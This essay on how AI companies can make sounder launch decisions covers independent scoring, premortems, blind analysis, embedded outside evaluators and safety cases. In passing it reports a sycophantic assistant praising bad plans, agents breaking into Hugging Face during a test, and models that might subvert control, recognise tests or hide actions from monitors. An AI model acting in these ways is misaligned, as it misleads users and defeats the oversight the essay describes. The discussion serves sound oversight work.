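The team could also have raters read ordinary conversations from each new version, and keep their judgements out of training. If the caving rate kept falling but the raters saw no improvement, the team would know to stop relying on that rate. These ratings are expensive, and they become less reliable with use, because each time the company picks the version that raters like best, it selects a little more for whatever happens to please them.

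## Remedies from research on decision-making

A launch committee can misuse even a valid score. The chair may announce a preference before anyone else speaks, the tester may keep her doubts to herself, and everyone may be too sure of the plan. Decision researchers have designed procedures to counter each of these failures, but have tested most of the procedures on students or managers working through invented cases.

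### Judging separately before discussing

Suppose *n* committee members each score the new assistant's helpfulness out of 100. If each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the error in the average score has a variance of

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

With five members, unrelated errors and a standard deviation (σ) of 10 points, the average score has a standard error of about 4.5 points. If the members hear one another first and the correlation between their errors (ρ) rises to 0.6, the standard error is about 8.2, not much better than the 10 for one person's score. The average is then about as precise as if it came from one and a half independent judges.

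The simplest remedy is for each member to write down a score before the discussion. This can't remove errors that the members already share, such as those from reading the same flattering table. Announcing the scores too early can do harm. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that came up later. The chair should therefore keep the scores private until members have told one another what they know.

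*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) describes the mediating assessments protocol, a procedure that keeps judgements independent. Before looking at the evidence, a committee lists the aspects of the decision that matter, such as candour, task completion and safety. Different people then rate each aspect from the facts, without seeing the other ratings. Each rating is called a mediating assessment. The committee discusses the decision as a whole only after all the ratings are in, and it may still use its intuition at that point.

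Kahneman had used a similar method in the 1950s to interview recruits for the Israeli army. Interviewers rated six traits one at a time, then gave an overall impression. The ratings predicted soldiers' performance much better than the army's earlier interviews had, and the final impression did about as well as the six ratings combined. In more recent research on hiring, Sackett and colleagues (2022) estimated that structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones.

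An employer can compare its ratings of hundreds of hires with their later performance, but an AI company has few major launches to learn from. The protocol also can't help if the list leaves out an important quality. A committee could rate every listed quality carefully and independently and still miss sycophancy because nobody had thought to include it.

### Making room for doubt

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had groups of business students recommend a strategy for a company, using one of three methods:

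- In consensus groups, members discussed the case openly until they all accepted a recommendation.
- In devil's advocacy, half of the group wrote a plan and listed its assumptions. The other half criticised it, and the first half revised it until both accepted the result.
- In dialectical inquiry, half of the group again wrote a plan. The other half started from opposite assumptions and built a rival plan. The two sides debated which assumptions to keep, then wrote a joint plan.

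Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, two kinds of structured conflict, both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy, probably because a critic can attack a plan without saying what would have to be true for another plan to work. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to work together again. A company that judged these methods by staff satisfaction would therefore choose consensus, even though it produced the worst recommendations.

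A later experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) used managers and again found that structured conflict improved decisions. Groups also became faster and better with practice. In both experiments, experts judged the quality of the plans, since no real company carried them out.

An assigned critic may be a poor substitute for someone who sincerely disagrees. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with people who argued the same view because the experimenter had asked them to. Groups came up with more and better solutions after hearing the sincere dissenter than after hearing a devil's advocate, even when everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed the view. Perhaps people don't expect to change the mind of someone who is playing a role, and so have less reason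 to rethink their own position.

The committee already has a sincere dissenter, the tester who found the new version ingratiating. If the chair asks a colleague to play devil's advocate instead of hearing from the tester, the committee may feel that it has dealt with objections it has only recited. An assigned critic is more useful when an anonymous vote reveals no real disagreement.

Some companies employ permanent critics. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, for example, reviewed a trial report that the company released in 2025 on the risk that its models might act against people's wishes. Anthropic released the team's review with the report, along with an independent review by METR, which had read a draft of the internal one. Such a team falls between the two conditions in Nemeth's experiment, because its members are paid to find faults but may also believe the faults are real.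 Nobody appears to have compared Anthropic's decisions with and without the team.

### Imagining that the launch has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before a project starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Each member spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. The leader then goes around the group, taking one reason at a time, until every reason is listed, and the team revises its plan. Because the exercise assumes failure, a member can name a weakness without seeming disloyal.

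*Back to the Future* (1989), a study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, found that participants gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. Placing the event in the past instead of the future made little difference by itself. The study did not measure whether the reasons were correct, so it can't support the claim, often made in management articles, that premortems make people 30% better at identifying why a project will fail. That figure comes from Klein's summary of the study.

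Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem. Participants read a university's plan for a flu epidemic and evaluated it in one of several ways. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in the ordinary way or listed its advantages and disadvantages. The plan was never tested, so the experiment can't show whether the participants' new level of confidence was more accurate. Klein had also invented the method.

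Lowering a team's confidence makes its forecasts more accurate only if the team was overconfident. If 70% of a company's launches go well and its team is 90% confident in each, a premortem that lowers the team's confidence to 75% helps. A similar drop would leave a team that started at 70% too pessimistic. A company could check whether its team is overconfident by recording a forecast before and after each premortem and comparing both with what happened.

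### Fixing the criteria and hiding the labels

When people may dispute what a result means, they can agree on the criteria before they see it. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) provide some evidence on this from large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome publicly in advance, only 2 found one. Registration probably explains part of the fall, because it prevents researchers from choosing an outcome after seeing the results. But existing treatments had also improved, which makes it harder for a new one to show a benefit.

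Written criteria can still be ambiguous, as the dispute over Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research showed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. To avoid such disputes, a company can test its criteria on a few invented results and check that its staff classify them the same way.

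In blind analysis, researchers make their choices about method while the result is hidden. Physicists often add a secret number to their data, settle every question about exclusions and corrections, and only then remove the number. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), in *Blind Analysis*, recommend the practice to other sciences. A simple way to apply it to the assistant would be to label the old and new versions A and B at random. The analysts would decide which conversations to exclude and how to count unclear answers before learning which version was which. Raters can be harder to blind, because they may recognise a flattering model from its style.

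Both methods prevent people from adjusting the analysis to get the answer they want. Neither corrects a poorly chosen question, and a team that looked only at its registered criteria would miss any problem it hadn't foreseen. The team can avoid this by reporting unplanned findings separately and testing them on new data.

### Asking opponents to design the test

In adversarial collaboration, which Kahneman promoted, opponents design a study together, write down what each expects, and publish the result jointly, often with a neutral colleague as referee. It works best when they disagree about something a study can measure. Kahneman had reported that daily happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. With Barbara Mellers as facilitator, they reanalysed the data and concluded in 2023 that happiness keeps rising with income for most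 people but levels off for the unhappiest.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, tried the method on a much harder question, the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read each other's arguments, discussed them and estimated this chance. Most of the worried group were specialists in AI risk, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

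The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, each group could explain the other's arguments, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

The researchers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But even the best cruxes would have closed only a small part of the gap between the sceptics and the worried group. They had fairly similar expectations about AI in the next few years, and disagreed more about how quickly it would transform the world after that. The sceptics put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

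With only 22 participants, the study is too small to show how often such discussions fail. It does suggest that two executives who disagree about the distant future won't resolve that disagreement in a launch meeting, and would do better to look for a disagreement that events in the next few months could settle.

Short-term results may not settle the larger question either. In 2025, the institute checked forecasts from an earlier tournament. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists had given 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, but participants' accuracy on such questions was not clearly related to how dangerous they thought AI was. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* make sharply different predictions about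 AI, and late in 2025 the teams behind them published a joint list of points on which they agreed. The exercise was useful, but it did not measure whether anyone had changed their mind.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, as VentureBeat reported. A competitor has a good reason to look for faults that the developer would prefer not to find. Anthropic itself justified the exercise by arguing that no single team can think of every useful test.

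### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into his company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Until then, outsiders had often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late. In July, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, long before any customer could use the agents.

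Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the team's six members have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as the company's own risk staff. They can't normally see customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings and can redact only narrow categories of information that it fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

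OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it introduced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for the other two.

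| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No routine access to the models' design |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and the monitoring of models | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
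| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of this work is directly relevant to the choice of objectives. Apollo will examine whether models were rewarded during training for subverting control, and Transluce will in effect check whether OpenAI's tests measure what they are meant to measure.

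OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

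The amount of access affects how much a clean report is worth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that training has rewarded some hidden misbehaviour. If evaluators with wide access would find it 60% of the time, and they report nothing, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 9%.

If narrow access means evaluators would find a problem only 20% of the time when there is one, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem only from 20% to 17%. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that evaluators never raise a false alarm.) It therefore helps that Apollo and Transluce can publish what they were unable to examine.

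Evaluators also depend on employees to speak openly to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one added that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, employees who share that fear will keep their doubts from evaluators, just as they might from a manager.

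Financial ties can also compromise evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its work as an evaluator and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company they have other significant business with. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends.

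The embedded teams have had little time to produce results. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explains that METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research came from a separate project that began before the pledge. He defends the redactions, arguing that full publication would have shown competitors how to speed up. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter METR review from October, relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but redacted nothing.

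### Safety cases and the search for confirming evidence

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to complete structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run with their most advanced models. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks that aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework.

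A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A developer might claim that a training run won't harm anyone outside the company because the model can't reach the internet, monitors would notice an attempt, and staff would stop the run in time. If each safeguard fails 5% of the time and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together about once in 8,000 attempts. But if a single problem can defeat all three, such as a model that has learned to disguise what it is doing, the combined risk could be close to 5%, and evidence for each safeguard separately would not reveal this.

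Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, a form of confirmation bias. For example, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft type with 30 years of service must be safe. Leveson would rather have engineers start from the possible accidents and work out how each could happen.

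Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument gives critics definite claims to challenge, whereas an executive's general assurance does not. Safety engineers can also require each author to list and answer "defeaters", the specific reasons why a claim might be false. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, suggest that a separate group write an opposing "risk case", which would make the review similar to dialectical inquiry. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's claims.

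These replies work only if the critics have time, information and some influence over the decision. In its February 2026 risk report, which resembles a safety case, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise its public report accordingly. An outside reader can therefore expose a weak argument, although the Nimrod's outside reviewers failed to catch its faults.

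OpenAI's guidelines address some ways evidence can mislead. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. This is OpenAI's own account, although Transluce's agreement gives its staff access to safety case documents.

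By 1 December, OpenAI was proposing that every developer prove its safeguards are adequate before a model crosses an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how this would be enforced. The proposal would define the levels largely by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay below a threshold based mainly on perplexity while its models became much more capable in other ways.

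### One launch from start to finish

Suppose the company with the helpful assistant uses all of these procedures for its next launch. The numbers are again invented.

1. **Criteria.** Before any results arrive, the committee lists what it will assess: task completion, candour, safety and reliability. It writes down which results would stop the launch.
2. **Blind assessment.** A different person assesses each quality, comparing versions labelled A and B. Each committee member reads the reports and privately scores every quality.
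3. **Facts, then scores.** The support worker, the data engineer and the tester tell the others what only they know. The chair then reveals the scores. For candour they are 80, 75, 78, 72 and 30. The average of 67 looks acceptable, but the chair asks the person who gave 30 to speak first.
4. **Dissent.** She is the tester, and she reads out conversations in which the assistant praised bad plans. The product manager replies that she has picked unusual cases.
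5. **A joint test.** They agree to try both versions on 1,600 new questions in which the user is wrong. She predicts that the new version will agree with the user at least 5 percentage points more often than the old one, and he predicts a difference of less than 2. The rates are 18% and 12%, a difference of 6 points with a margin of error of about 2.5. The result fits her prediction and not his.
6. **A premortem.** The members imagine that they launched anyway and had to withdraw the version after three months. One writes that users lost money on ventures the assistant had praised. The committee adds a follow-up survey of such users and decides in advance what would trigger a withdrawal.
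7. **Outside review.** The team writes down why it believes the version is safe to launch, and an evaluator with access to the records tries to refute it.

The committee postpones the launch, gives thumbs-up clicks less weight in training and repeats the joint test on new questions. It might have postponed the launch without this procedure. If it had let the tester's unease block a launch, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o update, it could have reached the same decision in an hour. The procedure is worth the extra time mainly when nobody knows beforehand whose doubts are justified.

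Most of the steps come from other fields.

| Step | Where the main evidence comes from | Use in AI organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores and assessments | Hiring | No published trial |
| Structured or sincere dissent | Experiments with students and managers | Anthropic has an internal review team, but nobody has published a comparison |
| Premortem | One experiment on confidence in a plan | No published trial |
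| Criteria fixed in advance, blind analysis | Medicine and physics | METR sets scoring rules in advance |
| Joint tests by opponents | Psychology | One study of AI forecasts, and one exchange of tests between companies |
| Embedded evaluators | Bank supervision | Under way since October 2026 |
| Safety cases | Aviation and nuclear power | In use at OpenAI, by its own account |

Companies use several of these steps, but no published study compares an AI company's decisions with and without any of them. A company could run such a study by randomly choosing which updates go through the full procedure. If 10% of updates normally have a serious fault and the procedure halves that rate, the company would need more than 400 updates in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few companies make that many important changes, so a realistic trial would have to count something more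 frequent, such as problems that staff find before launch and independent raters later judge to be real.
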